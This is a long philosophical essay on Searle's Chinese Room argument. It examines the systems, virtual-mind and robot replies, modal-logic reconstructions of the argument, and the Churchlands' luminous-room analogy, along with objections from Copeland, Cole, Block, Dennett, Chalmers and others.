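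Searle could reply that the man can now prove theorems after all, because part of him can. But that reply ignores the man's own denial, and Searle relies on such a denial when the man who has memorised the program says that he doesn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a more realistic example from a 2002 paper by Copeland. He says that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, yet few cricketers could solve those equations themselves.

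Damper calls the kidnapping story totally implausible. This doesn't help Searle, because he needs the Part-Of principle to hold without exception, and his own story has a man running an entire conversational program in his head. Searle could better reply that proving theorems may not require understanding, so the story shows at most that the principle fails for producing proofs. Copeland tries to cover understanding too by imagining that the researchers make the man's liver emulate a brain, but Searle would deny that an emulation understands anything.

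We can avoid this problem by taking computers out of the example. Suppose surgeons keep a Chinese speaker's brain alive in the abdomen of a man who knows only English, and connect it to its own microphone and loudspeaker. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but something inside him does. Searle can't object that only whole people understand things, because he saw nothing odd in saying that his own brain understands English, as Copeland notes. He could object that the second brain isn't really part of the man. But then he would have to explain why a memorised system is part of the man in the relevant sense, when it too has its own inputs and outputs and doesn't help him understand Chinese.

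Copeland therefore has the stronger argument. The man's failure to understand Chinese does not entail that the system fails to understand it, and the principle that would make this inference valid is false.

### A second mind in the same head

Supporters of the virtual-mind reply think running the program could create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such a mind to a character in a video game, who may speak only Chinese while another character on the same console speaks only English. Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and the philosopher David Cole developed it in the 1990s.

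Cole points out that Searle says very little about the conversation itself. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. His memories, beliefs and tastes do not affect what comes out of the room, although his diligence does. Cole concludes that if running the program creates understanding, the one who understands is not Searle. We should therefore expect Searle to report that he understands nothing, whether or not a second mind exists.

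Cole also imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers display different memories, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. Cole argues that the answerers must be two minds, since they have incompatible properties, and that neither can be identical with the single man or system that produces them both. This is less convincing, because a novelist can write two characters with incompatible memories without creating new minds. The answers are evidence of two minds only if they are evidence of any minds. Cole's first argument doesn't have this weakness, because it is conditional and leaves open whether there is any understanding.

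Some people make this point without defending strong AI. In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Tim Maudlin mainly attacked the idea that running a program could produce conscious experience, using an imaginary computer made of water buckets. He still thought that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". David Chalmers likewise described the man in the room as a "demon" who merely keeps the process going, so his own conscious states are irrelevant to what the system as a whole is like.

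A little notation shows exactly where the gap is. Rx again means that x runs program P, and Ux means that x understands Chinese as a result of that run. There are two ways to state what strong AI claims about P:

- **The runner understands.** □∀x(Rx → Ux). Necessarily, whatever runs P understands Chinese as a result.
- **Something understands.** □(∃xRx → ∃yUy). Necessarily, if anything runs P, something or other understands Chinese as a result.

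If Searle is right about the man, then ◇∃x(Rx ∧ ¬Ux): something could run P without itself understanding Chinese. This refutes the first claim, that whatever runs P must understand Chinese. To refute the second, that if something runs P then something must understand Chinese, he needs ◇(∃xRx ∧ ¬∃yUy): something could run P without anything understanding Chinese. He cannot derive this from the man's failure to understand, because something else in the same situation could understand.

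A defender of strong AI who makes only the second claim no longer holds that the computer itself understands, but still holds that the right program is enough to produce a mind. The proof from axioms 1 to 3 doesn't rule out this claim either. Its conclusion is that a system could run P without having a mind, but such a system could still have created a mind distinct from itself. Searle could strengthen axiom 3 to say that no formal process guarantees semantics in anything at all, but he would then be assuming what the Chinese Room was supposed to show.

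The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends Searle against these replies. He considers the memorising version decisive and dismisses the idea of a second understanding system inside the man as ad hoc. But he concedes, in a passage quoted by Damper, that such speculations "show only that the CRA [Chinese Room argument] is not a proof". Damper suspects that Searle's opponents would agree. The concession matters because Searle claimed to have refuted strong AI as a matter of logic, which requires a proof.

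The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also relies on plausibility. He imagines the room expanded to the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing. He finds it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could be accompanied by a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person doing the work. By contrast, Cole had imagined in 1984 that each of his own neurons was conscious, and aware of firing and of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. These neurons would find it implausible that they jointly produce someone who understands English, since none of them does, but they would be wrong.

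Cole's story suggests that we shouldn't rely on a component's view of what the whole can do. It gives us no reason to believe in the second mind, though, and Harnad and Penrose may well be right that there isn't one. Doubt is reasonable if the only evidence for that mind is the answers the program was written to produce. But this doubt is a judgement about which hypothesis is more likely, so it can't make Searle's inference valid.

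### The argument in modal logic

Other philosophers have tried to settle the matter by making the argument's modal terms explicit. In 2006 Damper fitted it into Roy Sorensen's scheme for thought experiments that attack a theory by showing that it rules out something possible. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, set out the five premises, where A □→ B means "if A were true, B would be true".

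| Premise | In symbols | Applied to the room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Strong AI is true |
| 2 | S → □I | If strong AI is true, then, necessarily, running the Chinese program brings understanding |
| 3 | (I ∧ C) □→ W | If that were so and Searle ran the program by hand, he would understand Chinese |
| 4 | ¬◇W | Searle could not come to understand Chinese in this way |
| 5 | ◇C | Searle could run the program by hand and pass for a native speaker |

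Mulder and Muller describe I simply as the implementation of the Chinese algorithm, and W as Searle understanding Chinese. The table needs fuller wording. Otherwise, premise 2 would mean that if strong AI is true, the program necessarily runs, and premise 4 would mean that Searle could never learn Chinese, even by taking lessons.

The five premises are supposed to be inconsistent, so everyone has to reject at least one, and their choice shows where they disagree. Searle rejects premise 1. People who think that no human could run the program reject premise 5, and people who think that Searle might understand Chinese without realising it reject premise 4. Supporters of the systems reply reject premise 2 or premise 3, depending on what claim I means. If it means that whatever runs the program understands Chinese, they reject premise 2, because they deny that strong AI implies this. If it means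 only that something understands Chinese, they reject premise 3, because Searle need not be the one who understands.

Mulder and Muller show that the five premises are consistent. Premises 1 and 2 give □I, and adding premise 5 gives ◇(I ∧ C). To contradict premise 4, we would also need premise 3 to establish that W is possible. It doesn't do so on the philosopher David Lewis's account of "if A were true, B would be true", which Mulder and Muller follow. On this account, the statement is true by default if no situation in which A holds is similar enough to the actual world to be relevant. If premise 3 is true only by default, it doesn't imply that W is possible. To derive the contradiction, Mulder and Muller add a further premise, which says that if I ∧ C is possible, and W would be true if I ∧ C were, then W is possible.

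Searle can accept the extra premise without weakening his argument much, because anyone who draws a lesson from the room already assumes that the situation isn't too remote to reason about. The repaired argument is valid, but supporters of the systems reply still reject premise 2 or 3.

The philosopher Michael Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, uses a different reconstruction. His first six premises tell the story. The person in the room knows no Chinese (1) but does know English (2). She receives sets of Chinese strings (3), with English instructions for correlating them (4) and for giving some strings in return for others (5). Her handling of the strings is indistinguishable from that of a competent speaker (6). The argument then continues:

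- **Premise 7.** If 1 to 6 are jointly possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.
- **Premise 8.** 1 to 6 are jointly possible.
- **Conclusion 9.** Syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer thinks the argument is valid but objects to premise 7, which he divides into two claims. The first, 7′, is that if 1 to 6 are jointly possible, the person in the room lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker. The second, which he labels SM for "Searle's mistake", is that if she lacks those mental states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. He does not dispute 7′, but he thinks SM is false.

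Shaffer's counterexample is a possible world very much like ours, in which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax by a law of nature. He compares this with actual emergent properties such as liquidity. In this world the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but she would if her system of syntax were rich enough. Syntax of the right kind is therefore sufficient for meaning there. Shaffer adds that this might be the actual world. He thinks the usual systems replies beg the question by asserting that the room or the person in it understands Chinese, whereas he claims only that syntax could be sufficient for semantics.

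Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replies that Shaffer has misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle's argument does not contain the alleged error. Modal scope is the part of a sentence that a word like "possible" or "necessarily" applies to. The claim that a program could run without a mind is much weaker than the claim that there could not be a world in which every run of the program comes with a mind. Shaffer's world is a counterexample to the stronger claim but does not refute the weaker one, just as a possible world in which all swans are white does not show that black swans are impossible.

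Searle made the modest claim. Hauser quotes him explaining in 1989 that conclusion 1 means "It is possible that (program and not mind)". To refute that, Shaffer would have to show that the program runs without a mind in no possible world. Describing one world in which it always comes with a mind doesn't show this. Shaffer also can't say that the program in the room is too simple, because Searle lets his opponents choose the program. If they choose a rich enough one, the person in Shaffer's world will understand Chinese, and Searle will look for his counterexample in a world that lacks the special law.

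Nute is therefore right about scope, although the modest claim still leaves room for a law like Shaffer's in our own world.

SM also has a simpler fault, which does not depend on unusual laws of nature. It infers that syntax cannot produce understanding anywhere from the fact that the person in the room lacks it. Copeland criticised the same inference without claiming that the system understands, so Shaffer's charge of begging the question doesn't apply to him. Copeland's objection is more damaging to Searle than Shaffer's is.

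### Does the man know that he doesn't understand?

All these critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Hauser also questions this and the assumption that a human could run the program at all. He says a man working on paper would be too slow even for an exchange of letters, and a man working from memory would make so many mistakes that the program would almost certainly crash or produce nonsense. But Hauser concedes in a note that these practical limits don't matter if the room is only meant to show that running a program is metaphysically insufficient for a mind. They matter only if Searle wants the stronger conclusion that the laws of nature in our world allow the program to run without a mind.

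Hauser's more serious objection concerns introspection. Normally, when someone doesn't know Chinese, both he and the people questioning him can tell. In the room, the questioners have excellent evidence that the man understands Chinese, but he feels that he doesn't, and Searle sides with him. Hauser replies that the man might understand Chinese unconsciously, and suspects that anyone capable of such a feat of memory would become aware of what the symbols mean. Functionalists and behaviourists do not treat a person's own report as decisive, so Hauser argues that the thought experiment counts against them only if one first assumes a view of the mind that they reject. Copeland similarly complains that Searle treats the man's denial as conclusive without giving a reason.

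Searle's case is better than this suggests, because he does not have to rely on introspection. We could show the man a hamburger and a salad and ask him, in English, which one a Chinese character refers to. He would have to guess. He couldn't translate Chinese sentences, and if someone handed him a card saying in Chinese that the building was on fire, he would look up a suitable reply but would not know to leave. Anyone could observe these failures, and it is hard to see how someone who failed in all these ways could understand Chinese in the ordinary sense. But they are the man's failures, so they leave open whether something else in the room understands.

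The premise about the man is still open to some doubt. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. He asks whether it is obvious that someone who had memorised the whole program would understand nothing. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, but thought the man in the room clearly had none. Damper also argues that running such a program is so far beyond human abilities that nobody, including Searle, knows what it would be like. He accuses Searle of "undersupposing", Sorensen's term for describing a thought experiment in so little detail that readers fill the gaps differently and disagree about the result.

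If Hauser or Damper is right, one of Searle's premises is less certain than he thought, but it is still a claim about understanding rather than neurobiology. It concerns what a person would understand if he could follow the rules and produce the answers but could not connect any symbol with what it stands for. We could change our minds about that by thinking harder about what understanding involves, or by asking the man more questions in English, without learning anything about how neurons work.

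## The view that the central premise is a scientific question

Some critics think nobody could prove axiom 3 by reflection, because whether syntax is enough for semantics depends on what meaning is, which we can only find out by research. If they are right, axiom 3 is a scientific hypothesis that Searle has mistaken for a logical truth, and conclusion 1 is no more certain than that hypothesis.

The best-known version of this view is Churchland and Churchland's 1990 reply to Searle, *Could a Machine Think?* They agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They also expect attempts to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols according to rules (classical AI) to fail, because they think brain-like networks are better suited to the job. But they object to Searle's claim to know in advance that classical AI must fail. Though they allow that axiom 3 may be true, they say that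 Searle "cannot rightly pretend to know that it is".

### Ninety percent of the weight

The Churchlands accuse Searle of begging the question. Classical AI assumes that syntactic elements with the right structure, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, can produce the same cognitive states people have. Axiom 3 contradicts this, so using it as a premise against classical AI assumes that classical AI is wrong. The Churchlands say that axiom 3 already carries "90 percent of the weight" of conclusion 1, which is the same claim with "programs" in place of "syntax" and "minds" in place of "semantics".

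This closeness is not a fault in itself, since the premises of any valid argument jointly contain its conclusion. Axioms 1 to 3 together entail conclusion 1, so someone who accepts axioms 1 and 2 but believes in strong AI has to reject axiom 3. To convince this person, Searle needs support for axiom 3 that doesn't already assume strong AI is false.

The philosopher Tim Crane wrote in 1991, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Searle begs the question by in effect denying the central thesis of AI. Crane made this objection even though Searle's assumption seemed correct to him.

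### The luminous room

Searle offers the room as support for axiom 3. To show that this kind of support is unreliable, the Churchlands go back to 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. They imagine an opponent who answers him before people have appreciated how closely the properties of the two match:

- **Axiom 1.** Electricity and magnetism are forces.
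- **Axiom 2.** Luminance is the essential property of light.
- **Axiom 3.** Forces alone are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
- **Conclusion 1.** Electromagnetism is therefore neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

The opponent supports the third axiom with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up. But everyone who has played with magnets knows that the room stays dark, and the opponent finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

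Maxwell could reply that the man is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If the man pumps once a second, the waves are about 300,000 kilometres long, whereas waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. His opponent would answer that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything essential to light under Maxwell's theory. Maxwell could then insist, correctly, that there is light in the room, but of a kind too feeble for human eyes, though people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

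According to the Churchlands, this leaves Maxwell with three things to say:

- The axiom about forces and luminance is false, and it begs the question even though it seems plausible.
- The experiment shows nothing of interest about the nature of light.
- Only continuing research can establish whether electromagnetic waves, under the right conditions, behave exactly as light does.

They think classical AI should answer Searle in the same way. The Chinese room may look "semantically dark", but this doesn't show that symbol manipulation can never amount to meaning, especially when people have only a common-sense grasp of meaning.

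The Churchlands also give historical examples of misplaced confidence. Bishop Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could be sound. William Blake and Goethe could not conceive of light as small particles. Some people in the twentieth century could not imagine that lifeless matter, however organised, could be alive. These intuitions were all wrong, but it would be easy to list correct ones. Nobody can conceive of a largest whole number, for example, and there isn't one. So the examples show only that what people find inconceivable is weak evidence about things they know little about, as meaning was in 1990. The Churchlands point out that a theory of meaning would have to cover animals as well as language, since a mound of fresh dirt signifies a gopher to a coyote, and an echo can signify a moth to a bat.

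The analogy is awkward for the Churchlands because Maxwell's room really does contain light, whereas they say that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. If the room runs the right program and understands nothing, strong AI is false. They could say that the program is the wrong kind, but Searle lets his opponents choose the program. They would do better to treat their opinion of the room as a guess that research might overturn. Defenders of classical AI can use the analogy without this difficulty because they don't have to share that opinion.

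The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker also endorsed the analogy in 1997, but he emphasised speed. We don't see very slow waves as light, and he thinks we don't recognise very slow computation as understanding for the same reason. This helps strong AI only if the slow room does understand and we fail to notice. If the room lacks an understanding that a faster machine with the same program would have, then running the program is not enough for understanding, as Searle says. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, another critic of Searle, accepts that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. Maudlin disagrees and holds that an extremely slow system could still think.

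### Identities that research discovers

The luminous room illustrates a general point about discoveries such as that water is H₂O. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, distinguishes defining a word from defining the thing it names. Any English speaker can define the word "water" as the colourless, odourless, tasteless liquid found in lakes and oceans, without doing any research. We define the thing itself by discovering through research that it is H₂O. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, makes the same point by saying that the concepts of water and H₂O are different concepts of the same thing.

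A person could therefore have both concepts, think as hard as possible, and never realise that they pick out one substance. But the identity is still necessary, as a short argument shows:

1. Water is necessarily identical with water, because everything is necessarily identical with itself.
2. Water is H₂O.
3. If water and H₂O are the same thing, whatever is true of water is true of H₂O.
4. Therefore H₂O is necessarily identical with water.

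Only step 2 has to be established by experiment. The argument assumes that "water" and "H₂O" name a substance rather than describe it. "The liquid in the lakes", by contrast, is a description, and some other liquid could have filled the lakes.

Suppose that understanding Chinese consists in running a certain kind of program, K. Then nothing could run K without understanding Chinese, just as nothing could be H₂O without being water, and Axiom 3 would be false in the metaphysical sense of "could". But we could still describe, without contradiction, a system that runs K and understands nothing, because the concepts of running K and understanding are different. They would be different even if they referred to the same thing, so we can't infer from their difference whether they do. Searle is right that syntax and semantics are different notions, but this supports conclusion 1 only in its weakest,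 logical sense.

This also answers Searle's complaint that the Churchlands confused the claim that computers *might* think with strong AI's claim that they *must*. The Churchlands can use "might" to express ignorance about whether strong AI is true, and still say that if it is true, computers with the right program must think. Similarly, before anyone had analysed water, a chemist could have said that it might turn out to be a compound of two gases, and that if it was, all water must be.

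AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt drew a related distinction in 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. They conceded that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that passing the Turing test guarantees understanding. But they thought his argument did not affect "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a programmed computer could convincingly meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They discussed three actual programs and called the evidence for the empirical thesis overwhelming. Searle could accept that thesis and keep conclusion 1, however, because a computer could meet the criteria without its program being sufficient for understanding. The threat to conclusion 1 is a hypothesis they did not list, that understanding *is* running the right program. We would need evidence to discover whether this is true, but if it is, it is necessarily true.

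### Two meanings of "formal"

Searle can still try to defend axiom 3 as true by definition. He distinguishes formal elements, "which have no intrinsic meaning or content", from things with intrinsic content. If "formal" means lacking intrinsic meaning, axiom 3 is hard to deny, because elements with no meaning of their own do not supply any.

But Searle calls programs formal in axiom 1 because their rules do not mention what the symbols mean, which is a different sense of "formal". A chemist can specify a molecule of water without mentioning that water is wet, but a glass of water is still wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Rey making this point about computers. He says that the objects a computation works on can and usually do have a semantics, and that "the semantics is not involved in the specification".

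| What "formal" means | Axiom 1: programs are formal | Axiom 3: the formal is not enough for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Specified without mentioning meaning | True by definition | Open to dispute |
| Lacking any meaning of its own | Open to dispute | True by definition |

Definitions can therefore guarantee either axiom, but not both. The proof of conclusion 1 is valid only if the word has the same sense throughout, so at least one of its premises must rest on something other than a definition. This is the best reason to think that Searle has presented a substantive claim about meaning as if it were a logical truth.

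### When to overrule an intuition

If a definition doesn't settle the matter, Searle has to rely on our conviction that nothing in the room understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Block, in a commentary printed with Searle's 1980 article, said that the argument gets its force from "intuitions that certain entities do not think". Block argued that we can and sometimes should overrule such intuitions. If certain robots belonged to the same natural kind as humans, we might have to change our concept of understanding to fit. A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature, such as gold or mammals, rather than one made up for convenience. Many people used to class whales as fish, and biologists overruled them because whales breathe air and suckle their young.

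Block also uses thought experiments himself, including one meant to refute the definition of intelligence as the ability to pass the Turing test. He imagines a one-hour test for which programmers list everything a judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each message, choosing what Block's Aunt Bubbles would say. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and continue until they have covered the whole hour. During the test the machine just looks up the replies. It would pass, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a jukebox". The list would be too vast to exist, but he says this doesn't matter, because the definition was supposed to capture the *concept* of intelligence, and a conceptual possibility is enough to refute it.

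If strong AI is a claim about what the word "understand" means, Searle can refute it by coherently describing a single program that runs without understanding. But if strong AI is a theory of what understanding *is*, like the theory that water is H₂O, a coherent description is not enough. Searle needs a case that could really exist, and our intuition about the room is poor evidence that such a case could.

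Pinker ends his discussion of the argument with a science fiction story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia retells it, aliens with a quite different anatomy discover that human heads are full of meat, and cannot believe that humans really think. The aliens are wrong, although their conviction may be as strong as ours that a room full of paper doesn't understand Chinese.

Still, biologists overturned the old view of whales by giving a better account of what makes an animal a mammal, not by pointing out that intuitions are fallible. Nobody has yet produced an equally good theory of understanding on which the room understands Chinese, so it is reasonable to go on thinking that it doesn't, at least until someone does.

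### The essentialist objection

In a 2003 paper, Wakefield developed this line of thought into what he calls the "essentialist objection", following earlier work by Block. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the objection treats a computational account of meaning as a scientific theory of what meaning is, not an analysis of our ordinary concept of it. We should therefore judge the account by how much it explains, not by whether it agrees with what we already believed. Scientific theories often have surprising implications for unusual cases. The theory that light is electromagnetic, for example, groups sunlight with radio waves, which are invisible. Searle therefore can't refute a computational theory just by finding an unusual case where its implications seem wrong.

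But Wakefield also criticizes computational theories, arguing that they leave meaning indeterminate because the same computation fits more than one interpretation. Searle uses this point in his passage about chess and the stock market, and the rule for two marks that computes "and" on one reading and "or" on another also illustrates it. A person who thinks "it is cold and wet" is not equally thinking "it is cold or wet", so if a computation fits both thoughts equally well, having one of them must involve more than the computation. Wakefield thinks the Chinese Room argument could succeed if Searle's supporters recast it in this way. He admits that it would then assume that our thoughts have reasonably definite contents, which he finds plausible but open to argument.

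This is a much better argument than the appeal to intuition. Its claim is that the theory fails to explain what it is supposed to explain, which doesn't depend on our feelings about a strange room. Maxwell's theory did not have this problem, because it assigns different frequencies to red and blue light. If it had described the two colours identically, physicists would have needed something else to tell them apart.

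A defender of strong AI could answer by denying that our thoughts are as definite as they seem, or by arguing, as McCarthy does, that a long enough conversation leaves only one reasonable interpretation. He could also say that a computer's connections to the world settle what its symbols mean, but then meaning would no longer come from the program alone. Neither Wakefield's argument nor any of these answers depends on looking inside a brain.

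### Searle's reply

Searle answered the Churchlands' article in his own. He calls the luminous room a variant of the systems reply, and says that arguments from analogy are notoriously weak because one first has to establish that the two cases are alike. He thinks these two are not. When physicists explain light as electromagnetic radiation, they are telling "a causal story right down to the ground" about what physical waves do. Formal symbols, he says, have no physical powers, and their only power as symbols is to bring about the next step of the program when the machine is running. Maxwell's contemporaries had to wait for research into electromagnetic radiation, but Searle thinks no similar research is needed on 0s and 1s, because the only properties of theirs that matter are abstract and computational, and we already know what those are.

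Searle then considers how the Churchlands might rescue the analogy by pointing out that every program runs on hardware, which has physical powers. He replies that if a computer gave off consciousness as it gives off heat, it would do so because of its physical features, and strong AI implies that those features don't matter.

He concludes that the analogy faces a dilemma. If syntax is abstract, like a mathematical structure, it has no causal powers and is nothing like electromagnetism. If syntax includes the physics of the machine that runs it, it does resemble electromagnetism, but the comparison no longer bears on strong AI.

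The abstract half of the dilemma is convincing within its scope. Thoughts have effects, such as making people reach for an umbrella, and an abstract structure has none, so a thought is not an abstract program. We can know this without an experiment. But few people would say that a program thinks when it isn't running. Strong AI is about *running* a program, which happens in a physical system. Searle himself says that the symbols in a running machine cause its next step, and several critics think that this causal organisation, which very different machines can share, lets strong AI avoid both halves of the dilemma.

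Searle is also too quick to say that there is nothing left to find out about abstract symbols. We know exactly how chess pieces may move, but nobody knows whether White can always force a win. Similarly, we can know exactly what a computer does with each 0 and 1 without knowing all that follows when it does this billions of times. We may be able to discover some of this only by running the program or proving difficult theorems. Meaning may not be among the results, but we can't rule it out just by knowing the rules.

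Searle's reply therefore weakens the analogy with light but not the general point about identities, which requires only that two concepts can differ while picking out the same thing. The difference he finds between light and syntax does not rule this out for semantics and the running of a program.

### Pain, water and understanding

Searle could have made a stronger reply by denying that minds are like water. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that pain is different from substances such as water. When we seem to imagine water without hydrogen, we are really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. We can't explain away imagined pain in this way, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. So if we can clearly imagine a brain state without pain, Kripke thought, we have a reason to believe the two are distinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia,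 Searle thought of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness, so he might likewise say that clearly imagining a program running without understanding is a reason to believe those two are distinct.

But understanding is less like pain than this reply requires. A student can leave a lecture feeling that he understood it perfectly and then discover in the exam that he did not. He could not be wrong about pain in this way, because whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. There is more to understanding than how it feels, and we may have to investigate what that is. Kripke's argument therefore helps Searle less than it would if strong AI were only a theory of conscious experience.

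Someone could agree that axiom 3 is a scientific question and still deny that it depends on neurobiology. The Churchlands expect it to, because they think a theory of meaning will have to explain how neurons code and transform sensory signals, and how memory, learning and emotion work together with the control of movement. They add that such a theory may force us to revise the intuitions Searle relies on. But a theory of meaning could also come from studying how children learn words, how animals use signals, or what various programs can and cannot do.

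## Whether the argument reaches running machines or only abstract programs

Axiom 1 is about programs, which are abstract sets of rules, but strong AI is a thesis about the physical machines that run them. In a running machine, one event causes the next. Several critics think that Searle's premises apply only to the rules and so don't justify a conclusion about the machine.

Searle chose the abstract framing deliberately. He says that whether a machine can think is a question about the physical properties of actual and possible systems, while whether it could think just by implementing a program is a question about the abstract properties of programs. He warns readers not to treat "syntax" as the name of a physical phenomenon with undiscovered causal powers. This keeps physics and neurobiology out of the argument from syntax, but only a physical system can implement a program.

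### A program on a shelf

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause even simple addition, let alone mental states. It has to be running. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a toaster. If we read a light square of bread as 0 and a dark one as 1, a toaster is a device that rewrites 0s as 1s. But heat browns the bread however we label the squares, so there is no puzzle about how syntax produces toast. Similarly, a computer may be able to get meaning from its many causal connections instead of from syntax.

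Chalmers made the same objection in 1996 with a parody of Searle's axioms:

- Recipes are syntactic.
- Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
- Cakes are crumbly.
- Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The recipe argument's premises seem as plausible as Searle's, but its conclusion is false. It wrongly draws a conclusion about baking from a premise about recipes, since a recipe isn't crumbly but baking produces something that is. Searle's wording has the same gap, because axiom 1 is about programs and strong AI is about running them.

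Searle has a good reply to the parody, which is that a recipe specifies its ingredients, while a program doesn't specify the material it runs on. Flour and butter make the cake crumbly, and anyone who uses wet clay instead is not following the recipe. A program can run on silicon or beer cans, so it cannot guarantee anything that depends on the material. The parody exposes a gap in Searle's wording, but it gives no reason to think that running a program could produce a mind.

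Some results don't depend on the material, however. A program for sorting names produces a sorted list only when it is run, but either a laptop or a clerk with index cards can run it. Running the right program could be enough for understanding if understanding is like sorting, but not if it depends on the material, as crumbliness does. Searle compares understanding to digestion, and says that a computer simulation of a stomach will not digest a pizza. His view is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a program.

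The earlier proof of conclusion 1 avoids the parody because it replaces Searle's axiom 1 with the stronger claim that *running* a program is a purely formal condition. Baking a cake is not purely formal, since the ingredients matter. But axiom 3 must then be the claim that no purely formal process, however complicated its organisation, guarantees meaning. That claim covers a huge range of physical processes, and it is much harder to defend as true by definition than the claim that marks on paper don't carry their own meanings.

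Dennett's objection does not apply to the room itself, because Searle is running the program by hand. But Searle infers that the system does not understand Chinese because the man does not, and this inference, which Copeland criticised, is invalid. The argument from syntax is valid, but its third axiom looks like a logical truth only while we are thinking about abstract symbols, so Searle cannot combine the two arguments into a purely logical one about running programs.

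### What a program adds to the hardware

In his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle argued that running a program adds nothing to a machine's causal powers, because the program has "no real existence" beyond the material that implements it. Dennett had described programming as changing the conditional dependencies between an object's states, that is, which state follows another under given conditions. He took Searle to be denying that such a change could give an object a mind, and replied that it "is precisely what could give something a mind".

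Searle saw a difficulty for his own view, which is that we often explain what a computer does by citing its program. For example, we might say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine is running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He answered that such explanations depend on the people who programmed the machine. He compared them to saying that a novel opens with a remark about happy families because it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. Without the programmers, he thought, we have only a pattern of events, which explains nothing about how the system works.

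But loading vi changes the physical state of the machine's memory, and pressing the key would have the same effect if everyone who had ever heard of vi were dead. Searle is right that the program adds no new force to the circuits, but a new arrangement can make a difference without one, just as filing a brass key into a new shape lets it open a different lock. Searle's own theory of the mind depends on this point. In a 1993 review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel quotes him comparing consciousness to liquidity, a property of a system of molecules. Liquidity also has no powers beyond those of the molecules, yet Searle doesn't conclude that it explains nothing.

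### Boden's toehold in semantics

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden denied that programs are purely syntactic. In a 1988 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, she wrote that a program's "inherent procedural consequences" give it "a toehold in semantics". She meant a causal semantics, which concerns what a symbol makes the machine do, rather than a denotational one, which concerns what a symbol stands for, as "Paris" stands for the city. An instruction might turn a pixel red or shift a car's gears, whether or not anyone interprets it.

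Haugeland went further in 2002, arguing that we can understand a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful.

This does little to show that a running program understands anything. A light switch also makes something happen, but nobody thinks it understands the word "on". Besides, the Chinese word for "hamburger" isn't an instruction to the machine. Inside the room, it only causes the man to look up more characters, so Boden still has to explain how this could connect the word with hamburgers.

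Boden also noticed that the room contains some understanding from the start, because the man has to understand the English of the rule book. *Weak Strong AI* builds on this "English Reply" to defend the modest thesis that a computer can achieve *some* cases of understanding solely by running a program. But the man learned English before he entered the room, so his understanding of the rules enables him to run the program and does not result from running it. It also has no obvious counterpart in an electronic computer, where voltages change and nothing reads a rule book.

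### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply agree that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They propose putting it in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so it can see hamburgers and pick them up. The proposal draws on a theory of meaning, developed by Dretske, Fodor, Millikan and others, in which an inner state gets its meaning from its causal links to the world. Roughly, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it uses some inner state to represent kiwis, and the presence of kiwis affects that state in the right way. The state could belong to a brain, a computer or a hydraulic machine.

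Searle made two replies. In the first, he adds a ticker tape of binary digits to the room, and the rule book now tells the man how to use them along with the Chinese characters. The man doesn't know that the digits come from a video camera. He has more work to do, but he is no closer to knowing what any character means. Searle concludes that sensors only supply more syntax.

Fodor objected in 1980 that the man may be the wrong kind of causal link. Even if a causal chain that runs through him doesn't give the symbols meaning, another kind of chain might. The ticker tape example also shows only what the man knows. According to the causal theory, a symbol's meaning depends on what it is connected to, which the man might not know. Searle rejects that theory, but the example is not an argument against it.

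Searle's second response is that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes his point. If a computer needs causal contact with the world, then handling symbols is not enough. Some of his critics accept this. Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not sufficient for having the brain's beliefs. Crane, who endorsed a version of the robot reply, wrote that it "concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation".

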